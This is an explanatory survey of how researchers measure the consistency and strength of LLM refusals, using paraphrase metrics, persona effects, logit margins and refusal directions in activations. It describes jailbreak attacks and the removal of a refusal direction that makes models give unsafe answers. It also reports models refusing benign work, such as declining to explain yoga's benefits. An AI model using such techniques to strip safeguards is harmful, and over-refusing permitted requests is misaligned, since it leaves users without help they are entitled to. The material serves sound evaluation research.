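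A model can also stop refusing without giving harmful help. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese translations, yet its rate of harmful help fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced certain words in harmful prompts that five Qwen3.5 models had refused. The refusal rate fell by 8 to 20 percentage points, but the share of answers judged harmful rose by at most 2.6 points. A flip rate based on refusals alone would count all these changes as failures.

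### Semantic Confusion in refusals of benign requests

With benign requests, the concern is that a model will answer one wording and refuse another. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested how models recommend local businesses. The models never refused questions that asked for a list of providers, but when questions about doctors and nursing homes asked for advice or whom to trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time. These wordings arguably ask for different things, though, since recommending a doctor to trust involves a judgement that listing names does not.

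Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, use the term Semantic Confusion for cases where a model refuses a benign prompt but accepts others with the same meaning. To measure it, they built a set of prompts called ParaGuard. They took 2,000 prompts from three collections of benign requests that look risky, including OR-Bench, and generated five paraphrases of each. A paraphrase had to pass three automatic checks:

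- Its sentence embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to that of the original.
- Its characters overlapped with the original's by no more than 0.90, so that the wording had really changed.
- A combination of three safety classifiers gave it a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70.

The resulting set has 10,724 prompts. Anonto and colleagues sent them to nine models at temperature 0 and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "cannot". For each refused prompt r, they found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings and gave each pair a confusion score:

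CS(a, r) = 0.4 × token drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Token drift is the average distance between the embeddings of matching tokens in the accepted prompt a and the refused prompt r. Probability shift is the average difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the two prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and the contrast is the difference in perplexity between the two prompts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

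The average of the five scores is CI(r), the Confusion Index of the refused prompt. Three figures then summarise a model:

- Confusion Index (CI) = the mean of CI(r) over all refused prompts
- Confusion Rate (CR) = the share of refused prompts with CI(r) of at least 0.75
- Confusion Depth (CD) = the standard deviation of CI(r) over all refused prompts

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
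|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
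| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse almost the same share of prompts, but their Confusion Rates are 40.9% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude from this that two models can refuse equally often while one treats similar prompts much less consistently. The Confusion Rate is easy to misread because it covers only refused prompts. For example, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B have fairly similar rates, but high-scoring refusals make up about 31% of all prompts for Llama and 2% for Mistral.

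### Problems with the Confusion Index

ParaGuard's cosine similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose enough to admit two questions that share a subject but ask for different things, and no person or judge confirmed that each paraphrase kept the intent. The risk check removes prompts that the classifiers rate as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, which leaves the ambiguous ones. Some paraphrasing methods made keywords softer or harsher, so versions of one request can differ in how risky they look. Some refusals that Anonto and colleagues count as false may therefore be defensible.

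A refused prompt may be compared with prompts that are not its paraphrases. The definition of Semantic Confusion requires two prompts to be sufficiently similar, but the scoring procedure uses the five nearest accepted prompts from the whole set, however distant they are. Each group contains an original prompt and up to five paraphrases, so all five neighbours can come from the refused prompt's own group only if the model accepted all five others. For Llama 2 13B, which refused 62.2% of prompts, many of the neighbours must come from other groups.

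A more basic problem is that the score rises as the two prompts become less alike. A model contradicts itself most clearly when it accepts one prompt and refuses another that is almost identical, but the token drift, probability shift and difference in perplexity would then all be close to zero, and so would the confusion score. A high score shows that the model processes the two prompts differently, which might explain why it treats them differently, but it is not evidence that the treatment is inconsistent.

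An analysis of Mistral 7B by Anonto and colleagues illustrates this. They grouped the prompts by similarity, overlap and risk, and found a Confusion Rate of 59% for close, low-risk paraphrases, 28% for close paraphrases with riskier wording, and 64% for paraphrases with low similarity to the original. They infer that the model contradicts itself most when it refuses safe paraphrases, but the highest rate was for the low-similarity paraphrases, where a contradiction is least clear. The group sizes imply that these three rates are based on only about 32, 18 and 14 refusals.

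The averages also fall in a narrow range, from 0.670 to 0.754. The Confusion Rate exaggerates the differences because its threshold of 0.75 lies at the top of that range. If each model's scores followed a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation in the table, the predicted Confusion Rate would be within five percentage points of the actual rate for seven of the nine models. The rate therefore adds little to the mean and standard deviation. On the same assumption, lowering the threshold to 0.70 would raise the rate to about 83% for Mistral 7B and 19% for Qwen 3 8B, reducing the difference between them from a hundredfold to roughly fourfold.

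Anonto and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold by trying different settings until the results were stable and easy to interpret, not by fitting them to human judgements of which refusals were contradictory. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model accepts some prompts and refuses others. It needs no weights or access to token probabilities. The last column of the table from Zhou and colleagues is a direct count of this kind.

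### Professional roles and earlier turns

Telling a model who the user is can change its answer to the same question. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open models 1,000 benign prompts about subjects such as violence and crime, with and without a sentence saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Refusals rose significantly for three of the four models when the sentence was added, although a person might take it as a reason to answer. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, showed no significant change and refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without the added sentence.

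The effect also appeared on real court documents. When Kucherenko and colleagues asked for the key information in 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, the supreme-court sentence raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%. The effect also varied by language. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the same sentence raised refusals of the benign prompts from an average of 1.6% to 25% in French, but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. Rephrasing the sentence made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to the claimed role rather than its wording.

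Earlier messages in a conversation can have a similar effect. Jordan asked nine commercial models for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either immediately or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the factual question first lowered compliance for all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. All 60 requests followed one template, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other requests. The results still show that a test which asks every question in a fresh conversation can miss large changes in behaviour.

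### Personality and role traits in the system prompt

Developers often use a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, to give it a role or personality. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, proposes two measures of how much such traits affect refusals. Trait-Induced Deviation (TID) compares refusal rates over a whole set of requests:

TID = average over traits of |refusal rate with the trait − refusal rate without it|.

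Trait-Induced Flip Rate (TFR) compares the decisions on each request:

TFR = share of all request–trait pairs where the decision differs from the one without a trait.

If a trait changes a share u of all decisions from refusal to compliance and a share v from compliance to refusal, it contributes |u − v| to the TID and u + v to the TFR. The TID can therefore be zero even when many decisions change, and it equals the TFR only if each trait moves decisions in a single direction. Adding traits can lower the TFR, because it is an average over them, but can never lower the ordinary flip rate.

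Cao wrote 15 traits of three kinds: roles suggesting a lack of restrictions, ordinary roles such as librarian or paediatrician, and personality traits such as curiosity. Cao used 12 for the main tests and for training, and held out three to check whether the results carried over to new traits. Cao tested three small open models on four sets of harmful requests and four of benign ones, and another model classified each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives the results before and after the training described in the next part. The refusal rates are for prompts without a trait.

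| Model and requests | Refusal rate | TID, points | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 71.4% → 77.8% | 6.4 → 2.6 | 12.4% → 5.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, benign | 14.0% → 15.5% | 6.9 → 1.1 | 11.4% → 4.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, harmful | 93.9% → 97.4% | 4.5 → 0.9 | 9.1% → 4.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, benign | 22.0% → 23.0% | 13.1 → 1.2 | 21.0% → 7.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, harmful | 77.0% → 91.8% | 12.7 → 2.2 | 18.1% → 4.7% |
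| Gemma 4 E2B, benign | 25.4% → 24.1% | 11.8 → 3.4 | 20.3% → 7.7% |

Before training, adding a trait changed 9% to 18% of decisions on harmful requests and 11% to 21% on benign ones. Ordinary roles and personality traits had an effect, as did roles that suggested a lack of restrictions. For Llama on harmful requests, the two measures together imply that an average trait moved about 9.4% of decisions in its main direction and 3.0% in the other. Neither measure shows whether the main direction was towards refusal or compliance. Some of the changes may come from random sampling or the judge, and a tester can estimate how many by running the prompts twice without a trait.

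Cao treats every such change as a fault, on the principle that a safety decision should depend only on the content of the request. This is convincing for a trait like curiosity, but less so for a role like paediatrician, which could make a question about medicine doses more likely to be legitimate.

### Training a model to ignore traits

Cao's general method, Trait-Invariant Safety Tuning (TIST), trains a model to respond to a prompt that has a trait the way the original model responds to the same prompt without it. It uses both harmful and benign requests, so the model cannot succeed by refusing everything. The training can match the original model's written answers, next-token probabilities or activations.

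The version that worked best, Trait-Subspace Neutralization (TraSN), matches only part of the activations. Cao first records how each of the 12 training traits shifts the model's average activation on harmful prompts, at the layer that best separates harmful from benign ones. The four directions in which these shifts vary most account for 77% to 79% of their variance. TraSN then uses LoRA to reduce the quantity

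‖(h(x, t) − h₀(x)) Uᵀ‖² / ‖h₀(x)‖²,

where h(x, t) is the activation of the model in training on request x with trait t, h₀(x) is the original model's activation without a trait, and the rows of U are the four directions. The method penalises differences along those directions and leaves the rest of the activation free to change, so the model can still adopt the style of a role.

TraSN reduced the TFR by more than half in every row of the table. The TFR also fell for the three traits not used in training, for example from 12.5% to 6.5% for Llama on harmful requests and from 19.1% to 7.0% for Qwen on benign ones. Average scores on mathematics, science and other general tests stayed within about half a point of the original.

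The choice of directions explains only part of this improvement. When Cao used four random directions for Llama instead, the TFR on harmful requests still fell from 12.4% to 8.5%, more than half of TraSN's reduction. But the random version refused 22.0% of benign requests, compared with 15.5% for TraSN and 14.0% for the original model.

The training also made models refuse more harmful requests when no trait was present, even though it trained them to match the original model's behaviour without a trait. Gemma's refusal rate rose from 77.0% to 91.8%. Cao suggests this happens because prompts with and without traits share the same LoRA weights. Flips on harmful requests may therefore have dropped partly because the models became more likely to refuse in general. The results on benign requests are better evidence that traits matter less after training, because refusal rates there changed by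 no more than 1.5 points while the TFR fell by about 60%.

Making a model more consistent did not always make it safer. When Cao trained Llama to match only the written answers, its TFR on harmful requests fell from 12.4% to 7.8%. But the model also refused fewer harmful requests (68.9%, down from 71.4%) and more benign ones (16.9%, up from 14.0%).

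## Scores of refusal strength from output probabilities, and statistics of their spread

A model's output probabilities show how strongly it favoured refusing, while a label records only whether it refused. A tester with access to these probabilities can compute a score without collecting many answers.

### What a label hides

Suppose again that the first word can only be a refusing one or a complying one. The refusal margin m is the refusing word's logit minus the complying word's, so it is positive when refusing is more likely. With greedy decoding, the model refuses at any positive margin, so margins of 0.5 and 7 get the same label. At temperature 1, the chance of the complying word is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 0.09% at a margin of 7.

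Prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding can differ in how consistently it refuses them when answers are sampled. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 2. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts received at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. The greedy label could not identify these prompts in advance because it was the same for all of them.

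Prompts that a model answers can also differ in refusal strength. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, reworded harmless prompts to make Llama 3.1 8B more likely to refuse them. The model still answered 658 of the reworded prompts, but for 99.7% of these, the probability of a fixed refusal sentence was higher than for the original wording. Some increase was expected because the rewording procedure searched for prompts that raised this probability, but a count of refusals would have missed it.

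The margin also limits what a small change to the prompt can do. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves for image classifiers that a change to the input can alter the top label only if the leading score and a rival score together move by at least the margin between them. The argument carries over directly to language models. A large margin therefore rules out flips from small changes, but a small margin only makes them possible, since the scores may not move at all or may move in the other direction.

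### The log-probability of a refusal opening

The simplest score is the logarithm of the probability that the answer begins with a fixed refusing phrase. For "I can't", which Llama models split into three tokens, it is

log p("I") + log p("can" after "I") + log p("'t" after "I can").

The score is never above 0, and values closer to 0 mean stronger refusal. Wang and colleagues use the negative of such a score, which they call the refusal loss, so a lower loss means stronger refusal. Signs below are reversed where necessary so that a higher value always means stronger refusal.

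Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the log-probability of "I can't" as a refusal score on Llama 3.2 3B, summing the probabilities of the versions with straight and curly apostrophes. They compared the score with labels for 11,000 complete answers. The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals, and the score had an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At 0.764, the score is useful for comparing groups of prompts but unreliable for single ones.

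Habibi and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the score from the model's activations. The threshold that best separated refused from answered prompts was a predicted score between −26 and −28, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a hundred billion. They conclude that the score is very low even for prompts the model refuses. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure, because a model that regularly opens its refusals with "I can't" must give those words a substantial probability. The low threshold may come from a poor fit, since the regression has no constant term and classified only 64% to 70% of new prompts correctly.

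The choice of phrase affects the scores a good deal. Wang and colleagues scored the 658 answered prompts using openings of different lengths from the sentence "I can't fulfill that request."

| Text scored | Mean log-probability, original wording | Mean log-probability, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | −11.6 | −1.4 |
| "I can't" | −22.3 | −5.9 |
| Whole sentence | −24.5 | −8.4 |
| Whole sentence, average per token | −3.5 | −1.2 |

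For a typical prompt after rewording, the model gave "I" a probability of about 25% but "I can't" only about 0.3%, and it answered all of these prompts. This illustrates Wang and colleagues' warning that "I" is not specific to refusal. An answer can also begin "I would suggest". Longer phrases are more specific, but each extra token lowers the phrase's probability, so scores are comparable only for the same phrase.

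For some models and prompts, "I" is a much better sign of refusal. In *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, Llama 3 8B gave "I" a probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions that require hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. "I" opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other answers, most of which began with words such as "The" or "To". For Qwen3 8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers.

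Even these low error rates matter when refusals are rare. Qwen3 refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 answers, so about 40% of its answers that opened with "I" or "As" were not refusals. For Llama, which refused more often, the figure was about 13%. A tester should therefore check how well an opening predicts refusal for the model and the kind of prompt under study.

The score of a better-chosen phrase can track refusal rates closely. Wang and colleagues reworded each of 100 benign prompts four times, with progressively higher scores for the refusing sentence. Across the four sets, the sentence's mean log-probability per token rose from −1.19 to −0.89, −0.58 and −0.26, and Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%. The score ranked the sets correctly, but it is not a probability of refusing. In the last set, the full seven-token sentence had a typical probability of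 only about 16%, partly because a model can refuse in many other words.

### Refusal words against compliance words

A score can cover several openings at once. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that usually begin a model's refusals. Calling the total P, their score is

log(P / (1 − P)),

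which is zero when the model is equally likely to start with one of these tokens or with anything else. It separated harmful from harmless instructions on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the same formula to models that also take images, and uses it to detect shifts too small to change the refusal rate.

Another approach compares refusal words with compliance words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use 26 refusal entries, such as "I cannot" and "illegal", and 21 compliance entries, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". They split the entries into tokens, take the ten highest logits from each list and average them. Their Logit-Margin Score is the compliance average minus the refusal average. Reversed to match the convention here, the margin at step t of the answer is

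m_t = average refusal logit − average compliance logit.

Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the margin is also the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two sets of tokens.

Averaging logits can give the margin the wrong sign. Suppose two refusal words have logits of 10 and 2, and two compliance words have logits of 7 and 6. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the margin is −0.5, which seems to indicate compliance. But if the model chooses among these four words, it picks a refusal word 94% of the time, because nearly all the probability goes to the word with a logit of 10.

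*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) avoids this problem by adding up e^z for the logits z in each list and taking the logarithm of each sum before subtracting, which gives a margin of +2.7 in the example. The study traces how parts of a model contribute to refusal, and it repeats its measurements with 16 random word lists of the same size. If the real lists produce no larger an effect than the random ones, the result provides little evidence about refusal.

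### Temporal Logit Observability

Park and colleagues compute the margin before the answer starts and again at every token of the answer, a method they call Temporal Logit Observability (TLO). They tested it on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 60 harmful requests under each of three attacks. One attack builds up to the request over several turns of conversation, one adds an optimised string of characters, and one puts the request in a fixed template. The models answered with greedy decoding, and a safety classifier labelled each of the 720 attacks as successful or not.

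The average margin over the first five tokens differed by more than one standard deviation between successful and failed attacks. It predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.680 for the margin before the first token. The number of tokens before the margin first favoured refusal did slightly better, at 0.784. A simple search for refusal phrases in the finished answer reached 0.748, so the margin is only slightly more accurate, and its main advantage is that it is available early.

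The pooled figures don't show the large differences between models. For the first five tokens under the optimised-string attack, the AUROC was 0.964 for Llama 3.1 8B, although only five of those attacks succeeded, and 0.550 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which is close to guessing. The average over the 12 combinations of model and attack was 0.717, which suggests that part of the pooled 0.771 comes from differences between combinations rather than from the score's ability to distinguish prompts within each one.

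TLO is also meant to distinguish attacks that succeed equally often. For each combination, Park and colleagues calculate a relative position,

(successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (benign requests − all harmful requests),

where each term is an average margin and the benign requests have the same attack format. A value of 0 means that successful attacks look like harmful requests in general, and 1 means that they look like benign ones. Reversing the sign of the margin leaves the ratio unchanged. The template attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen, but the relative positions, calculated from the margin before the answer and the average during it, were 0.35 and 0.84 for Llama and 0.14 and 0.31 for Qwen. The failures therefore seem to develop differently, though the confidence interval for the distance between the two models is wide.

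One weakness of the ratio is that it shrinks towards 0 as attacks succeed more often, because the average for all harmful requests includes successful attacks. It is also unstable when the benign and harmful averages are close. For Mistral 7B under the template attack, they differed by only 0.06 before the answer began, and using only the failed attacks as the harmful reference moved the relative position from −0.18 to −3.10.

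### When the scores lose track of behaviour

A margin of zero does not reliably mark the boundary between refusing and complying. Before the first token, the average margin on harmful requests favoured compliance in all 12 of Park and colleagues' combinations. Even for Llama under the conversation attack, where 95% of the attacks failed, the average was −1.45. Averaging the logits may partly explain this. The scale also differs between models, with an average of −11.97 for Qwen under the same attack, so the raw values do not show which of two models refuses more strongly.

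The lists are in English. The method needs the logits of all the listed words, but some commercial services report only the 20 most likely tokens. When Park and colleagues simulated this limit on Llama, only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens remained visible, and the resulting margins were almost uncorrelated with the full ones.

The format of the expected answer also affects the score. Epifantsev and colleagues took hazardous questions that Llama usually refused and offered it four possible answers. When they also told the model to reply with a single letter, the probability of "I" fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. The score correctly reflected that the model had stopped refusing, but if a tester mixes formats in one set of prompts, the scores will reflect differences in format as well as in the requests.

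Scores for the first few words can also miss a refusal that breaks down later. Tian, Li and colleagues (*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, 2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. The model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.9 and 1 for 32 of them, but in 22 of these cases it began to refuse and then gave harmful content. Testers who compare fine-tuned models therefore need to check some complete answers, because fine-tuning can weaken the link between an answer's opening and the rest of it.

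### Four statistics of spread

Once each prompt has a margin, a tester can use statistics to summarise how the margins vary across n prompts. The same statistics apply to activation scores and gradients.

- The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
- The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- A low quantile, such as the 5th percentile, is the margin that only the weakest 5% of prompts fall below.
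- The threshold share is the proportion of prompts with a margin below a chosen value.

Three sets of margins show how these statistics differ. Each set has only three prompts, so the lowest margin replaces a low quantile. The threshold is 1. The last column gives the mean of 1/(1 + e^m) over the margins m in each set.

| Margins | Mean | SD | CV | Lowest margin | Share below 1 | Average chance of complying |
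|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 6 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5, 7, 13.5 | 7 | 5.31 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 33% | 13% |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 100% | 38% |

The standard deviations here divide by n. Dividing by n − 1, as many statistics programs do, would give CVs of 0.14, 0.93 and 0.20.

For the first two sets, which have the same mean, the CV is a useful warning that one prompt may be much weaker than the rest. But the set 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 has a CV almost as low as that of 6, 7, 8, even though all its prompts are close to flipping. The standard deviation is even more misleading, since it is lowest for this set, where the margins are similar only because they are all small. In terms of the variance split from the first section, the variance between these prompts is almost zero, but the variance within them averages 0.235, close to the maximum of 0.25.

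High spread can also be harmless. In the second set, the margin of 13.5 adds as much to the standard deviation as the margin of 0.5 does, although a very firm refusal is not dangerous. Lowering the 13.5 to 7.5 would reduce the standard deviation from 5.31 to 3.19 without making the weak refusal any stronger.

### Why the coefficient of variation breaks down

The coefficient of variation (CV) divides the standard deviation by the mean, which makes sense for quantities such as weight, where zero means none and negative values are impossible. Margins can have either sign, and their mean can be close to zero. For margins of −1.0, 0.1 and 1.2, the standard deviation is 0.90 and the mean is 0.1, so the CV is 9.0. Shifting every margin by the same amount leaves the standard deviation unchanged but changes the CV. Adding 0.1 halves the CV to 4.5, subtracting 0.1 makes the mean zero and the CV undefined,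 and subtracting 0.2 makes the CV −9.0.

Taking the absolute value of the mean removes the negative CVs, but models that behave in opposite ways can then have the same CV. A model with margins of −8, −7 and −6 nearly always complies and one with margins of 6, 7 and 8 nearly always refuses, yet both have a CV of 0.12.

The location of zero also depends on the word lists. Park and colleagues varied their lists for Llama under the conversation attack, using the same 60 requests each time. The table gives the margins before the first token, with signs reversed. It also gives CVs, calculated by dividing their standard deviations by the absolute values of their means.

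| Word lists | Mean margin | SD | CV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.55 | 1.95 | 1.26 | 0.967 |
| Without "sorry" | −2.21 | 1.78 | 0.81 | 0.960 |
| More refusal words | 0.43 | 2.07 | 4.81 | 0.964 |
| More compliance words | −4.00 | 1.95 | 0.49 | 0.964 |
| Five entries in all | 2.61 | 1.74 | 0.67 | 0.971 |

The CV varies tenfold while the standard deviation and the AUROC hardly change. Few of these attacks succeeded, so the AUROCs are imprecise, but the CVs do not depend on whether an attack succeeds. The standard deviation also depends on such choices, falling from 2.57 to 1.05 when Park and colleagues averaged the 50 highest logits in each list instead of the five highest.

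Log-probabilities don't change sign, but their coefficient of variation (CV) depends on the length of the phrase. If adding a word lowers every prompt's score by 2, the standard deviation stays the same while the mean moves further from zero, so the CV falls.

Another weakness of the CV is that it does not change when refusal strength falls by the same factor on every prompt. If fine-tuning divides margins of 6, 7 and 8 by ten, the CV is still 0.12, but the average chance of complying rises from 0.1% to about 33%.

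### What to report instead

The median margin, a low quantile and the share of prompts with margins below a threshold show how firmly a model usually refuses and how many prompts are close to flipping. The standard deviation is a useful addition if the tester reports it in the margin's units, with the mean. The coefficient of variation (CV) is informative only when all the margins are clearly positive, their zero point is meaningful, and the means being compared are similar, and even then it adds little to the standard deviation.

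A low quantile is better than the lowest margin because the lowest margin tends to fall as the tester adds prompts. A low quantile still needs a large set of prompts, since the 5th percentile of 100 prompts depends on about five of them. A threshold share of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 1 point with 1,000.

The threshold should be justified. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answers, kept only questions where the chosen option's probability exceeded the next one's by at least 0.10, to reduce the effect of small numerical differences between graphics chips. For refusals, a tester could measure how far rewording typically moves the margin on one group of prompts, then count the prompts in another group whose margins are smaller than that. The groups should be separate because a prompt whose margin exceeds its own measured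 movement cannot have flipped, so checking the threshold on the prompts used to set it would be circular. The threshold must also be the same for every model in a comparison, which makes sense only if their margins are on the same scale.

Quantiles can show a general weakening before any label changes. *HiFA4* (2026) measured the gap between the top two logits on general question-answering tests, before and after reducing a model's calculations to 4-bit numbers to save computing resources. With the simplest 4-bit method, the gaps became noticeably smaller even on questions that every version answered correctly. Accuracy on those questions did not change, but lower quantiles would have shown the shift. Refusals could weaken in the same way when developers compress or fine-tune a safety-trained model.

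Testers should report these statistics separately for harmful and benign requests, since a model that refuses everything has high margins on both. If they pool the two sets, a model that distinguishes them well will have a large spread simply because it refuses one set and answers the other.

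## Activation statistics: the refusal signal inside the model

A tester who can read a model's activations can look for signs of refusal before the model computes its output probabilities. The usual method is to average the activations separately over harmful and harmless requests, then score each prompt by how far its activation lies in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. The tester can compute this score without generating an answer or having a judge grade it, but the score depends on which layer and token the tester chooses.

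### Computing a refusal direction

The method comes from Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. It uses the chat template, a fixed text that the software puts around the user's request. The end of the template marks where the user's turn stops and the assistant's begins, so several template tokens follow the request. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of them. Arditi and colleagues find the refusal direction in four steps:

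1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and record the residual stream at every layer and every template token after the request.
2. For each layer and token, average the activations over the harmful requests, and separately over the harmless ones.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful average to get a vector r. A model with 32 layers and five such template tokens has 160 of these vectors.
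4. Choose one vector, using 32 more requests of each kind. The best one stops refusals when removed from the activations and causes them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with activation h can then get either of two scores:

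projection = r̂ · h

cosine similarity = (r̂ · h) / ‖h‖

For h = (4, 1), the projection is 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8. The length of h is 4.12, so the cosine similarity is 0.92. If the activation doubled to (8, 2), the projection would double to 7.6, but the cosine similarity would stay at 0.92 because it doesn't depend on the activation's length.

Zero has no special meaning on either scale, so a coefficient of variation calculated from raw projections would be unreliable. A prompt's position between the harmless and harmful averages is easier to interpret than its raw projection. In the example, the harmless average has a projection of 0.2 and the harmful average 5.2, so the prompt lies 72% of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one.

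Subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, because safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones. Epifantsev and colleagues instead subtract the average for prompts the model did not refuse from the average for prompts it refused, then score each prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation and the resulting direction. This direction is more closely tied to the model's behaviour, although the refused prompts may still differ from the others in subject and wording.

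Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that cosine similarity is sensitive to minor formatting changes, and they strip final punctuation from prompts before reading the activations. Testers should format all prompts the same way, especially if they read the request's last token, which is often a full stop or question mark.

### Whether the direction controls refusal

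A direction can separate two sets of prompts without affecting what the model does. To test its effect, Arditi and colleagues changed the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In one test they removed the direction at every layer and token, replacing each activation h with

h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

For h = (4, 1), this leaves (0.96, −1.28), which has a projection of zero onto r. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the other test, adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

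These tests show that the direction affects refusal, but a tester has to check separately whether natural differences in the score between prompts predict which ones a model will refuse.

### One direction or several

Later studies confirm that one direction can control safety refusals, but they find that other directions can too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to train vectors that cause refusals when added and stop them when removed. They found several such directions with independent effects, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of all sums of a few basic directions with non-negative weights. They also found that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, since removing one may change how later layers use the other.

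The direction computed from averages also carries information unrelated to refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed it from Gemma 2 9B, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a trained direction lowered the score only to 56.7.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For safety refusals, one direction worked nearly as well as two, three or five. Three ways of computing that single direction gave different directions with similar effects. But when the researchers told the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not control refusal reliably.

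Models may also use different directions for different reasons to refuse. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the non-safety sets.

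In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used more closely matched prompts than Joad and colleagues and found more overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. Two of the four called for a refusal, one because the request was unsafe and the other because the answer was unknowable. The directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. Some of the differences that Joad and colleagues found may therefore come from the topics of their prompts.

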